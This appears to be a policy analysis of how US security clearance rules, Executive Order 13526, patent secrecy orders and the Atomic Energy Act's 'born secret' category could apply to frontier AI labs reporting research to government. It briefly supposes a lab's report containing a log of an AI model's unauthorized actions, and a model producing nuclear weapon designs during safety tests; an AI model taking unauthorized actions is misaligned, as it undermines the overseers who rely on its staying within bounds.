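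The London and Tokyo offices would be a smaller problem as long as little of the lab's work was classified. The lab could keep those offices out of the classified work and show DCSA how it separated them. But if researchers in all its offices shared one code base and one set of chat channels, the lab would have to divide both before any classified research began.

Rented computing would cause the most difficulty. A cloud company that held classified data for the lab would need its own clearance, and the lab would need one at the same level or higher. Large American cloud companies sell separate services for classified work, but the lab's training cluster is in an ordinary commercial data centre with other customers and uncleared technicians.

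The delay depends on what the government classifies. If it classified only the benchmark and its results, foreign ownership issues would hold the lab up for perhaps nine months, after which a few cleared people would be enough. If it classified the lab's main research, the data centre would hold the lab up even if the paperwork went faster.

When a subsidiary will do all the classified work, DCSA can clear only the subsidiary and exclude the parent company from classified information. This suits a foreign-owned manufacturer with one American factory that makes military parts. It would also let a lab set up a small cleared subsidiary to receive threat warnings. It doesn't work if the secret is the parent's own training method, because the researchers who use the method work for the excluded parent.

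Some labs may already have a facility clearance, but outsiders can't easily tell because companies aren't allowed to advertise it. Companies can advertise jobs that require a personnel clearance, so a lab's job postings are a reasonable clue.

### Sponsorship for a lab that only reports

A lab that has no classified contract and only sends a regulator a monthly account of its research may still be eligible for a clearance. Under the rules for agencies, the agreements that can support a clearance include licences, memoranda of understanding and "other legitimate U.S. or foreign government requirements". The manual for companies also covers cooperative research agreements. CAISI's agreements with labs include joint research and testing, so they might well qualify.

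The harder condition to meet is that a company must need access to classified information. A lab doesn't need that access to describe its own unclassified work. Jones lists the lack of an obvious, genuine need for classified access among DCSA's top reasons for rejecting sponsorships. A lab that only reports therefore probably couldn't get a facility clearance, but it wouldn't need one. It could give its unclassified file to a cleared official, who could keep the government's copy on a classified computer.

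The lab would need a clearance once the regulator sent something classified back, such as a question based on intelligence or the results of a secret test. An agency could request a limited clearance for that one agreement if it explained the compelling need and accepted the risk in writing. Agencies can also clear individuals directly, outside the industrial programme, which might be enough if only one executive had to hear a warning.

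Homeland Security also shares classified information about cyber threats with employees of some companies that have no classified contract. The company must run critical infrastructure, such as banks or power plants, and have neither a need to store the material nor an existing facility clearance. Foreign ownership doesn't necessarily rule a company out, because the department can propose safeguards. If the other agencies object to those safeguards, the president's national security adviser can settle the dispute.

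The programme could work for warning labs about spies, especially if the government adopted CSIS's proposal to designate frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure. But it exists to pass cyber threat information to companies and has no procedure for receiving a lab's research. Its ban on storage would also prevent a lab from keeping even the classified reply.

### The Energy Department's access permits

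Nuclear law has a more generous precedent. Under 10 CFR Part 725, a company without a government contract or sponsor can ask the Energy Department for a permit to use Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear secrets, in its own business. For example, a firm that wanted to enrich uranium for power stations could apply for the secret technical information it needed, as long as it concerned civil uses of nuclear energy.

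A company with the permit does not need a government customer, but it still has to meet the security requirements. Its staff need L or Q clearances, and the department has to approve the place where it keeps the data. Foreign ownership can still block approval. The hypothetical lab would therefore not need a sponsor, but it would still face most of the same problems with its investors, foreign staff and computers.

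A similar permit for AI could let a company start the process itself if it has a legitimate commercial use for a government secret. A small lab could then apply to use the classified hacking benchmark without waiting for an official to invite it. This would partly address the complaint that large labs know more than their rivals about what the government wants. The rule that a company cannot apply for its own facility clearance is a regulation, so the executive branch could probably make this exception without Congress.

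The permit is a weaker model for disclosure because it was designed to bring government secrets into companies, not to send a company's research to the government. A lab can already do that with an unclassified file.

### RAND's models for securing labs

A government that mainly fears theft from the labs could set security rules for them without clearing the companies or classifying their work. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the think tank RAND, proposes three ways to enforce such rules and a fourth approach that relies on voluntary cooperation. It draws on 17 interviews and seven existing regimes, which include the National Industrial Security Program, the cybersecurity clause in defence contracts, and rules for nuclear power, health records and payment cards.

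| Model | How it would work | Nearest defence equivalent | Security, per Mitch and colleagues | Burden on labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | A new law binds every high-risk developer, and a Commerce Department institute inspects and penalises them | DCSA's inspections and its power to revoke a clearance | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | Labs must meet security standards before agencies can use their models | Cybersecurity clauses in defence contracts | Medium | Medium |
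| Industry certification | A consortium sets the rules and outside assessors check them | Outside assessment of contractors' cybersecurity | Medium to low | Light |
| Voluntary cooperation | The government shares intelligence and offers help with vetting staff and testing defences | Threat briefings for cleared companies | Low | Light |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, since nobody has tried any of the models on frontier labs. The order is plausible, because a lab can give up federal sales if the conditions become too expensive, and a consortium that needs members has reason to keep its standards easy to meet. Only the first model would cover a lab that sold nothing to the government and preferred to be left alone. It is also the only one designed specifically to counter foreign intelligence services.

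The industrial security rules behind a facility clearance protect classified information, so they don't cover a lab's weights or training methods unless those are classified. Under the first model, RAND's standards would protect the lab's own systems directly, and the outline doesn't require every researcher to be a US citizen. Labs would also have to disclose some information through incident reports and quarterly risk reports.

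Oversight would depend on inspectors, and those who cover the defence industry are stretched. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) reports that in the 2025 fiscal year DCSA carried out more than 4,600 security reviews and recorded over 800 violations and over 1,000 open vulnerabilities at cleared companies. Jones calculates that the agency reached about half of the 9,370 facilities due for a yearly assessment. Officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for each year a review is delayed.

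A regulator of frontier labs might have only a dozen companies to visit, so yearly inspections would be realistic. Finding inspectors would be harder, because the labs are also trying to hire people who know how to secure a training cluster.

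## When the government can classify research a company did itself

The US government normally can't classify research that a company paid for and carried out itself. Executive Order 13526, the source of most classification rules, covers only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. A lab that sends an agency a report may give the agency some control over the information in it. The better reading of the order is that the agency controls only its own copy, but no court appears to have decided the question for a company's own research. A lab has much less protection from classification if it writes its report under a government contract or receives classified test results.

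### The four conditions

The order was still in force in August 2026, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). The office oversees classification across the government. Under the text in the Information Security Oversight Office's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an official may classify information for the first time only if it meets four conditions:

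1. The official is an original classification authority, which means that the president, the vice-president or an agency has given them written power to make such decisions.
2. The US government owns the information, produced it, had someone else produce it, or has it under its control.
3. It concerns one of eight listed subjects.
4. The official reasonably expects a leak to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

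A lab's report could easily meet every condition except the second. A CAISI analyst who found a training method alarming couldn't classify it, but could ask an official who has the authority to do so. The listed subjects include cryptology, the weaknesses of important systems, and "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", which would cover most of what a frontier lab does. The official could probably also describe the damage that would result if a foreign state got the method.

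The order excludes basic scientific research from classification only if it is "not clearly related to the national security", a condition that removes much of the protection. A theorem about why neural networks work on data they have never seen would probably be exempt. A method that halves the cost of training a model to hack is harder to call basic, and an official could argue that it is clearly related to national security. NASA's classification rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Information Security Program* (2021), place the agency's secrets mainly in applied research, technology and operations, and most of a lab's work would also fall into those categories.

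Officials also may not classify information to restrain competition or prevent embarrassment. If they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they should leave the information unclassified. But a lab can't enforce that last rule in court, because under the order's express terms it creates no rights a court could review.

A president could change these rules with a new executive order. *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that classification depends almost entirely on executive orders, with nuclear information the main exception. A new order could drop the ownership-or-control condition, but that order might not survive in court. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that classifying private AI research would require new legislation, which would still face a serious First Amendment challenge.

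### Does sending a report give the government control?

Suppose a lab with no government contract emails an agency a description of its training method. The government doesn't own the method, and nobody produced it for the government. An official who wants to classify it has to argue that the agency now controls it.

There is a respectable argument that the official could classify the method itself. The order defines information as "any knowledge that can be communicated", as well as documents. An agency that holds the description of the method and decides who may read it has some control over that knowledge. Control must also mean something beyond ownership and production, or the order would not list it separately. If this argument is right, classifying the method would mean that the lab's engineers had classified information on their laptops.

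The order doesn't define "control", which is a problem for the argument. A federal regulation on classified information, in the eCFR, defines it as the authority of "the agency that originates information", or its successor, to regulate access. An agency that receives a lab's report didn't originate it, so under a literal reading the agency might not control even its own copy. For requests about its records, the CIA instead defines control as ownership or the legal authority to regulate access to records, according to the eCFR. That definition fits the copy in the agency's files better, but it still doesn't cover the copy on the lab's server.

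The clearest official guidance comes from the Department of Defense, whose classification manual covers research that a contractor or individual does independently. If the researchers had no access to related classified information, officials may not classify the results, with two exceptions:

- The government first acquires a proprietary interest in the information.
- The contractor or individual asks the government to bring the information into the classification system, while keeping ownership.

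The second exception would be pointless if merely sending a report gave the government control. Under the manual, if researchers submit their own work for a classification decision and then refuse to go through the clearance process, officials may not classify that work either unless the government acquires a proprietary interest in it. The NSA, which decides which models count as covered frontier models, is part of the Defense Department, so the manual should apply to it.

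NASA takes a similar approach. Its staff may examine a company's proprietary information to see whether it should be secret. But under the Code of Federal Regulations, a company's proposal is outside NASA's jurisdiction if the agency declines to support it. NASA can advise the company to protect the proposal, and can tell the company to handle it "as though classified" while another agency gives an advisory opinion. The rule contains no penalty for a company that ignores the advice.

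The manual for companies in the industrial security programme is even stricter about what officials may classify. The eCFR lists two requirements for classifying information that a contractor develops outside a classified contract. The information must incorporate classified information that the contractor had already received, and the government must at least partly own it, have produced or commissioned it, or control it. Research by an uncleared lab that has never received classified information couldn't meet the first requirement.

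All this guidance favours the lab, but none of it binds every agency that might receive a report. The Defense Department could also revise its manual without asking Congress.

The order lets US officials classify information that another government supplies in confidence. If Britain sent Washington a paper on AI safety in confidence, officials could classify the American copy, but Britain could still publish its own. Protecting a copy is therefore different from controlling everything its author knows. The example doesn't settle whether the government could stop a lab from publishing its own research, because a lab is subject to US law in a way that Britain isn't.

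Two court cases come close to the question, and the government won both. In the D.C. Circuit's *American Civil Liberties Union v. United States Department of Defense* (2011), the ACLU sought records about fourteen detainees at Guantánamo Bay, from which the government had withheld details of their capture, detention and interrogation. The ACLU argued in its brief that officials couldn't classify information derived from what detainees had been forced to experience. The ruling gives some support to officials who want to classify facts that private people know at first hand. But the case differs from one about a lab's training method, because the disputed records were the government's own, they described a government programme, and the people who knew the facts were in government custody.

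The other case concerned Danny Stillman, a retired employee of Los Alamos National Laboratory who wrote a book about nine trips to Chinese nuclear sites. Officials initially refused to clear any of it. The judge at first rejected the government's claim that courts cannot review classification decisions, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. But Sullivan (2007), in *Stillman v. Central Intelligence Agency*, ruled for the government. Stillman had signed several agreements that required him to submit his writing for review, some of them after he retired. A lab that has signed nothing is in a much stronger position. Before a lab sends a report, its lawyers should read any agreement with the agency at least as carefully as they read the order.

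### One report in four situations

The hypothetical disclosure, which contains a compute breakdown, a training method and a log of unauthorized actions, illustrates the differences. The table assumes the narrower reading of "control" is correct.

| What happens to the report | What officials may classify | The lab's original |
|---|---|---|
| The lab volunteers it | Their own analysis and possibly their copy | Stays free |
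| The lab writes it under a government contract | The report, and research the contract paid for | Not free, though earlier research probably is |
| An agency combines it with a classified assessment | The combined document | Stays free |
| An agency returns it with classified test results | The results, and anything that repeats them | Stays free if nobody adds the results |

When a lab volunteers a report to the government, an official's memo about the report is the government's own product, so an official with the right authority can classify it. Whether officials can also classify their copy of the report is disputed. If they did, the lab could still post the original on its website, and government staff might have to keep treating their copy as classified. Under NASA's rules, for example, publication by anyone requires an immediate review of the classification but doesn't automatically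 end it.

Officials can decide whether to classify a report after it arrives. They can classify it even after a journalist has requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, provided that it meets the usual conditions and a senior official takes part personally. A lab that wants to know how an agency will treat its report should therefore ask the agency for its position in writing before sending anything.

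The government has the strongest case for classifying a report if it pays the lab to write it, because the lab then produces it "for" the government. An original classification authority can classify the text, including a description of a method the lab invented years earlier. The Defense Department's manual still protects the lab's older notes on the method from classification if the lab did that work independently and without access to related secrets, unless the government acquires a proprietary interest in it. The contract's data-rights clauses could therefore determine whether the lab can keep using its own method freely.

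The lab could even lose its copy of the report, because when a classified contract ends, the company must return what the government gave it and what it produced for delivery. It may keep copies for two years if the agency doesn't object, and needs the agency's approval to keep them longer. Before signing, a careful lab would date its earlier research and store it separately.

CAISI's agreements with labs cover joint research as well as testing, and fall somewhere between volunteering and contracting. If CAISI staff and a lab's engineers run an experiment together, the government has at least helped to produce the results. It is much less clear that a background paper the lab wrote beforehand becomes the government's product when the lab hands it over.

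Suppose an intelligence analyst writes a report that combines the lab's compute figures with secret estimates of a Chinese lab's progress. The analyst doesn't need original classification authority to mark the report Secret, because the analyst is only carrying forward someone else's decision to classify the estimates. This is derivative classification, which applies to anyone who incorporates, paraphrases or restates classified information, or generates it in a new form.

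Nearly all classification decisions are derivative. In the 2017 fiscal year, the last with government-wide figures, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which warns that the agencies' data was notoriously poor. People who make derivative decisions must be trained every two years and rely on a marked source or an official guide. Defense Department staff may not mark something as classified from memory or because the general topic feels sensitive.

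The analyst should also mark each part of the document separately. The lab's figures would be marked "unclassified" even though the whole document was Secret, and the lab's original would be unaffected.

Officials can sometimes classify a compilation even when every item in it is unclassified. The order allows this if the combination reveals an additional connection that meets the usual conditions for classification and that the separate items don't reveal. For example, five labs might each send the government a monthly figure for the computing power they give to automated research. One lab's figure might mean little, but a table of all the labs' figures could show that the country's progress depends on a single data centre, and an official might reasonably classify the table.

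Each lab could still publish its own figure. A lab could probably also publish a similar table it built from public sources, because a compilation can be classified only if it meets the ownership-or-control condition. Classification by compilation is therefore a bigger problem for a regulator that wants to publish industry totals than for the labs that supply the numbers.

Suppose the NSA returns a lab's report with a Secret appendix on how the lab's model performed in classified hacking tests. The lab must have cleared staff and an approved place to keep the appendix. The original report on the lab's ordinary computers stays unclassified, but a new version that mentions the results is classified. A cleared employee who adds "the model broke into the test network in six hours" has derivatively classified the new version and must mark it and move it to an approved computer.

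Lietzau, a Pentagon official, described the same principle to a court in a dispute over a document the government had released to the ACLU by mistake, saying that classification "carries over" when someone reproduces the information in a new document. The order encourages people to put a small amount of classified material in a separate addendum, which would let the lab keep using the rest of its report.

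The effect on later research is harder to contain. The Defense Department's protection for independent research applies only if the researchers had no access to classified information associated with their work. Once a lab's engineers have read the appendix, the department could argue that their next project on the same hacking skill no longer qualifies. The contractor manual sets a higher bar, requiring that the new work incorporate the classified information and not just concern the same subject. A lot of ordinary engineering falls between those two tests. For example, an engineer might read that the model exploits a certain kind of flaw and then change the training data to prevent it. That change may or may not reveal the secret finding.

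A lab could reduce this risk by giving the appendix only to a few people who don't work on the model, but they would be the least able to fix the model. Before it returns any results, the Defense Department should say in writing which later work it would regard as associated with them. Without that statement, a lab might sensibly decline to read the results, which would defeat the purpose of the test.

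A lab can challenge a classification decision, but only through people authorized to access the information. A cleared contractor first asks the agency for a remedy and can then file a formal challenge. If the agency doesn't respond within 120 days, the contractor can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. The panel had more than 1,200 appeals pending in August 2026, and over half of its docket exists because agencies missed their deadlines, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. An uncleared engineer can't use this process, even if the classified information describes the engineer's own invention.

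### Secrecy orders on patents

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order a private inventor who files for a patent to keep the invention secret, even if the inventor has no government contract, clearance or access to classified information. The Patent and Trademark Office screens new applications and shows potentially sensitive ones to defence agencies, including the Defense and Energy departments. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must order secrecy, and the office withholds the patent.

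A secrecy order on a patent application lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it every year for as long as an agency considers secrecy necessary. An inventor who violates the order can lose the right to a patent and face a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. Inventors can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation for the damage an order causes. They can't avoid the screening by filing abroad first, because they need a licence to file abroad for an invention made in the United States until six months after the US application.

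About 6,000 secrecy orders were in force in the early 2020s. Most were renewals, and the government typically added around a hundred a year. Many cover inventions that the government paid for or partly owns. "John Doe" orders, which bind private inventors in whose work the government has no property interest, most resemble a frontier lab's situation. In the 2010s the government usually issued a few dozen or fewer of these a year.

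George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order in 1978 for an encryption device. The government withdrew the order within a few months, after Davida and the university protested publicly. Most inventors have less chance of starting a public dispute, because the order limits what they can say about the invention.

The Department of Defense classifies a patent application under a secrecy order only if its contents warrant it. Otherwise, the department handles the application as controlled unclassified information, a label for sensitive material that isn't classified. The manual's instructions on patents don't repeat its ban on classifying independent research. The executive order's ownership-or-control condition should still apply, but a lab could reasonably worry that filing for a patent would give officials a new argument for classifying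 its research.

The simplest way for a frontier lab to avoid a secrecy order is not to file a patent application. Applications normally become public after 18 months, so a lab that wants to hide a training method from competitors already has good reason to keep it as a trade secret. If the lab files and receives a secrecy order, the order restricts the lab's own disclosures of the invention, including any paper its researchers planned to publish.

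## Restricted Data: nuclear research that is secret from the start

A lab that avoids government contracts and patent applications can usually keep its research out of the classification system, but US law makes one big exception for nuclear technology. A physicist with no clearance and no government money who invents a better way to enrich uranium could be committing a crime by explaining it to a colleague. Some researchers have looked to this rule as a model for AI. Under a similar rule, a training method could become secret as soon as someone thought of it.

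### The words of the Atomic Energy Act

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 calls the protected information Restricted Data. The category takes in "all data concerning" any of three subjects:

- the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons"
- the production of "special nuclear material", which mainly means plutonium and enriched uranium
- the use of that material to produce energy

Information leaves the category only when the government declassifies it or moves it to another one.

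The definition covers information by subject, regardless of who did the work. Unlike information classified under Executive Order 13526, nuclear information on the three subjects is classified without an official's decision or any tie to the government. It is "born secret", meaning secret from the moment someone creates it, and officials decide only when to release it. The Act doesn't forbid the research, but it does forbid passing the results to unauthorised people. Quist points out in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that people without a clearance could create Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it.

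The first draft of the 1946 Act would have let basic nuclear science circulate and restricted only the related technical information. But a witness told senators that the two "run into one another in indescribable confusion", and early in 1946 news broke of Soviet spying on atomic projects. The senators dropped the distinction and put both in one category, which the 1954 Act kept with small changes.

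Congress seems to have given private research little thought when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, since almost all American nuclear work then took place inside the government's own project. According to a 1980 House committee report, the Attorney General told the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the nuclear programme until 1975, in 1947 that Congress had probably meant to cover private work. He admitted that this reading was "not lacking in difficulties" and suggested adding the words "whatever the source or origin" to the Act. Congress never added them, so the government's claim over private research rests mostly on the word "all" in the Act's definition of Restricted Data.

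### How officials apply the category

The Act's three subjects are too broad for a reviewer to use in deciding how to handle a particular document, so officials write classification guides. A committee of seven Manhattan Project scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, laid the basis for the first ones in late 1945. They sorted topics into those to release at once, those to consider releasing and those to keep secret. The head of the organisation that wrote a document and an expert reviewer both had to agree to release it before a declassification officer made the final decision. In 1947 about 120 scientists and engineers reviewed roughly 1,200 documents and recommended releasing more than 1,000 of them, according to Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*.

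The rules for the first public account of the bomb project, published in August 1945, included a test for deciding what to disclose. Officials had less reason to withhold information if 15 competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it in a good college laboratory within a year.

Some guides identify Restricted Data by how a technology is used. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Classification Bulletin WNP-23* (1969) covered lasers, which have many innocent uses. Classified information about an ordinary laser became Restricted Data only to the extent that it revealed a nuclear use, such as designing weapons or producing special nuclear material.

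The Energy Department, which inherited the commission's secrets, published its first general regulations on the subject in 1998. They listed 14 areas of information presumed to be unclassified and six presumed to be classified. The department could treat privately generated information as Restricted Data only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary personally decided so in writing. The Act still applies from the moment of creation, though, so an inventor waiting for that decision can't be sure what is safe to say.

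The rules are looser for most methods of separating isotopes, including ways to enrich uranium. Researchers may work openly until a method shows "reasonable potential" for producing useful quantities of special nuclear material. Quist jokes that this information becomes classified at "adolescence" instead of at birth. Under a 1972 notice, "any person" with a working process was to contact the commission for instructions, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

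As passed in 1954, the Act allowed a death sentence, if the jury recommended it, for communicating Restricted Data in order to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The penalties are now prison and fines, and they also cover people who have "reason to believe" that the data will be used for either purpose. The Attorney General can ask a court to block a disclosure in advance.

Nobody can patent an invention that is useful only in nuclear weapons. Under the 1954 Act, someone who invented a new way to produce special nuclear material had to report it to the commission or apply for a patent within 90 days. A nuclear inventor therefore can't keep an invention from the government by not applying for a patent.

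### Gas centrifuges in the 1960s

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas fast enough to separate the slightly lighter uranium-235, which fuels reactors and bombs. In 1960 several American companies began exploring the technology. The Atomic Energy Commission was worried because centrifuge plants could be small and easy to hide. Its studies, collected in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), warned that building a secret plant would "not be too difficult".

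The commission had some control over centrifuge companies through access permits, which let companies use the government's nuclear secrets. In return for a permit, a centrifuge company would have to share its technical data and license its inventions to the government for a royalty. A company that started from scratch didn't need the government's secrets, so it could avoid these terms until April 1961, when the commission applied them to centrifuge companies whether or not they wanted its data.

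The commission's lawyers then struggled for years to write a general rule for private Restricted Data. In 1965 a Justice Department lawyer said the department was "not completely satisfied" that the Act covered private data at all. The commission's own expert conceded that the objections had "substantial merit". The department eventually accepted a version that didn't specifically mention criminal penalties. After more public criticism and redrafting, the commissioners were still unconvinced in January 1969, and they never issued the rule.

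In the mid-to-late 1960s, according to Quist, the commission asked four permit holders to stop their private centrifuge research. All four complied, which ended this line of business for them. They couldn't publish their designs or sell them freely, and their engineers couldn't take the secret details to an uncleared employer. None of the companies challenged the commission's authority in court, perhaps because they had little to gain from suing the agency that regulated their industry.

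Secrecy did much less to contain centrifuge technology abroad. West German engineers already had advanced centrifuges in 1960, and the United States tried to persuade its allies to classify them. News of the talks leaked, and a front-page story in the New York Times that October helped make centrifuges better known around the world, according to the National Security Archive.

### KMS Fusion in the 1970s

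Late in 1969 a Michigan company called KMS Industries consulted the commission about its research on laser fusion, which aims to release energy by firing powerful lasers at a pellet of hydrogen fuel so that it implodes and its atoms fuse. Some of the same physics helps in designing hydrogen bombs, so the company might have been producing Restricted Data in its own laboratory.

Keith Brueckner, the physicist behind the work, had worked at Los Alamos and had led a review of laser fusion for the commission while its weapons laboratories were studying the subject in secret. He then joined KMS and began filing patent applications, according to a history from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory (PPPL). Scienceline (2015), drawing on the historian Alex Wellerstein, adds that the commission had shown no interest when Brueckner first brought it the idea. In an oral history for the American Institute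 of Physics (AIP), Brueckner recalled going to the commission's director of classification and getting approval for KMS to continue.

Without a general rule on private data, the commission returned to a method from the 1950s, the "no-fund contract". The government paid nothing under these contracts but gained a legal basis for controlling who could see the results. The commission's lawyers had said a few years earlier that making private people sign such contracts would be "very unorthodox".

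KMS lost some control over its publications. Last Tech Age's *KMS Fusion* (2015), a post on a physics blog, says that Brueckner could publish the details only after John Nuckolls, of the government's Livermore laboratory, had been allowed to publish related work. The source is weak, but if it's right, the government decided which of two rival groups could claim credit first. KMS could still announce results. Physics Today's *KMS claims thermonuclear neutrons from laser implosion* (1974) reports that the company issued a press release in May 1974 saying it had detected neutrons that it believed came from fusion.

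The patents led to a long dispute with the government. KMS's founder, Kip Siegel, was trying to raise money when officials classified the company's patent applications, according to *The Hottest Story Ever Told?*, an opinion piece in The New York Sun. This would have made raising money harder, because investors weren't allowed to read the applications. Siegel collapsed while testifying to Congress in March 1975 and died soon afterwards. By 1976 KMS was working under a government contract. GAO's *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc* (1978) found that the company had met all its contract requirements and made unique contributions to the manufacture of fuel pellets.

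Secrecy probably hurt KMS, but it may not have ruined the business. Laser fusion turned out to be very hard. No experiment got more energy from a pellet than the laser delivered until 2022, when a government laboratory did it with a laser that had cost billions of dollars.

Parts of the field remained secret long after KMS's announcement. In December 1993, the Energy Department decided to declassify more of it. Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994) reported that researchers from Japan, Germany and elsewhere were getting a more detailed look at Livermore's experiments.

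### SILEX in 2001

The Australian company Silex Systems developed SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation), a way to enrich uranium with lasers. On June 26, 2001, the US Energy Secretary determined that certain privately generated information about the process was Restricted Data, the first such decision under the 1998 regulations.

The Federation of American Scientists first described SILEX as the only case of its kind, then published a correction. A former head of the Energy Department's classification office remembered KMS, and the current head remembered another laser process. The current head also said there was "a long history of us going out to people" in the private sector whose work needed a review, so the known cases are probably not the only ones.

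Classification limited what Silex could publish. The company could not put the secret details in an ordinary patent, because a patent has to explain publicly how an invention works, and American staff who handled those details needed clearances. Silex still continued developing the process with American partners. In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a commercial plant, but nobody built it.

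The SILEX case suggests that a private technology can survive being secret from the start if its customers are few and used to secrecy. Companies that enrich uranium already have guards, cleared staff and government inspectors. A frontier lab, by contrast, sells to millions of people and updates its products every few months. It would also have to separate a secret training method from the many ordinary tools built around it.

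### *United States v. The Progressive*

The best-known test of the Act began in February 1979, when Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. Morland had worked from public sources and interviews, without access to classified documents. A copy went to the Energy Department so it could check the technical details. The department replied that parts of the article were Restricted Data and that the magazine could publish if it cut or rewrote them, but the editors refused.

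On March 26 Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred the magazine from publishing the article. This was a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before publication, which American courts very rarely allow. The government accepted that much of the information was already public but argued that Morland had combined it in a way that revealed something new.

The magazine's appeal was still pending in August, when Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, sent a letter containing much the same information to three members of Congress and several newspapers. The government got an order against a student newspaper in Berkeley on September 15. The next day a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter, which officials hadn't known it had. The government dropped both cases on September 17.

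The appeals court had heard arguments four days earlier and never ruled. No higher court has decided whether the government can use the Act to silence someone who worked out a nuclear secret independently, and other judges don't have to follow Warren's preliminary order. The government didn't prosecute anyone. In 1980 the Energy Department told Congress that it had been "successful in achieving court enforcement" of the Act, though the order had lasted about six months.

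An unsettled law can still deter publishers. The magazine's side spent about $250,000 on the case, an expense most publishers would rather avoid. In 1950, *Scientific American* cut several sentences about the hydrogen bomb at the commission's request and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

*The Progressive* case is also a less useful guide to AI research than its fame suggests. The Federation of American Scientists points out that such disputes with writers involved secrets the government already had. A new training method would be more like SILEX, in that the government would first learn about it from its inventor. *The Progressive* is closer to an AI model piecing together a bomb design from public facts.

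### AI models that produce weapons information

The Act may already cover such a model. Zhang and Henderson argue in a Princeton analysis, *AI "Born Secret"?*, that a model's answer could be Restricted Data even if the model had learned only from public sources. In their view, the weights themselves might be born secret if anyone can download them and extract a bomb design. If the company instead runs the model behind filters that can block the design, perhaps only the answers would be.

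A criminal case would also depend on what the developer intended or had reason to believe. Zhang and Henderson note that Warren inferred the magazine's state of mind largely from the danger of the information. They suggest that a court could do the same with a lab, especially one that had publicly warned of nuclear risks. That would be perverse, since a lab that tested its models and published its concerns would be in more legal danger than one that never tested them.

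The conclusion that there is a "high chance" of liability seems too strong, because it relies heavily on a preliminary ruling that binds no other court. A prosecutor would struggle to show bad intent if a lab had installed filters and promptly reported a failure to the Energy Department. The government would also risk confirming in court which of the model's answers were correct. An order to stop the release of downloadable weights seems more likely than a prosecution, because nobody can recall the weights once they are public.

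In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified his work. They expected the legal risk to grow as AI models approached the level of a physics undergraduate, and frontier models are now well past that level.

Most of what governments want to know about automated AI research, including compute figures, training methods and ordinary incident logs, falls outside the Act's three subjects. But if a model gives an accurate nuclear weapon design during a safety test, the transcript could be Restricted Data as soon as the model writes it. An engineer who emailed it to an uncleared colleague to ask whether the answer was right might break the law. A lab that wants to test whether a model can produce such a design therefore needs an arrangement with the Energy Department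 before it starts.

The largest labs can resolve this privately with officials. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and a procedure so that smaller developers can do the same. They also warn that the federal Act might override state laws on AI and nuclear risk, including provisions like those in SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024. A state that wants reports on such risks would be safer asking whether a lab ran the tests than asking for the results.

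### Proposals to copy the category for AI

The most detailed proposal goes well beyond secrecy. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations and monitor those above 10^22. Article VIII would restrict four kinds of research:

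- training methods that greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the computing power it needs
- ways to train AI across scattered computers or to evade the treaty's limits
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- better designs for AI chips

An international body would sort this research into "controlled" work, which governments would monitor, and "prohibited" work, which nobody could carry out, fund, teach or publish. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal if it didn't advance general abilities. Under Article IX, each country would have an agency to maintain contact with researchers in neighbouring fields and securely receive reports of accidental discoveries. The treaty's enforcers could interview researchers, track their jobs and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

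Scher and colleagues cite the 1946 Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for restricting a whole subject in advance, including private work. But a nuclear inventor may do the research as long as they keep it secret, whereas an AI researcher would break the treaty by doing prohibited research even if they worked alone and told no one. The precedent therefore supports the treaty's limits on publishing much better than its ban on research.

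The case for the ban rests on arithmetic. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After *n* years, a developer could match today's 10^24-operation model with

10^24 ÷ 3^*n* operations.

After five years, that is about 243 times less compute. A limit on large training runs would slowly stop working, because ever smaller runs could produce the same model. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no other way to make the limit last. They are probably right if the aim is to stop progress for decades, but a government that only wants to protect one lab's lead doesn't need anything so drastic. Scher and colleagues accept that there is no political will for the treaty yet.

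In their discussion of domestic law, Mark and Scher call the Atomic Energy Act a "ready precedent" for classifying sensitive AI research, including work by universities and companies, though they don't specifically endorse doing it. Such classification would need new legislation, which they argue must give an agency explicit authority because courts now expect it for rules of great economic or political importance. They also reject the Defense Production Act as a substitute, since Congress wrote it mainly to secure supplies, not to stop people from publishing.

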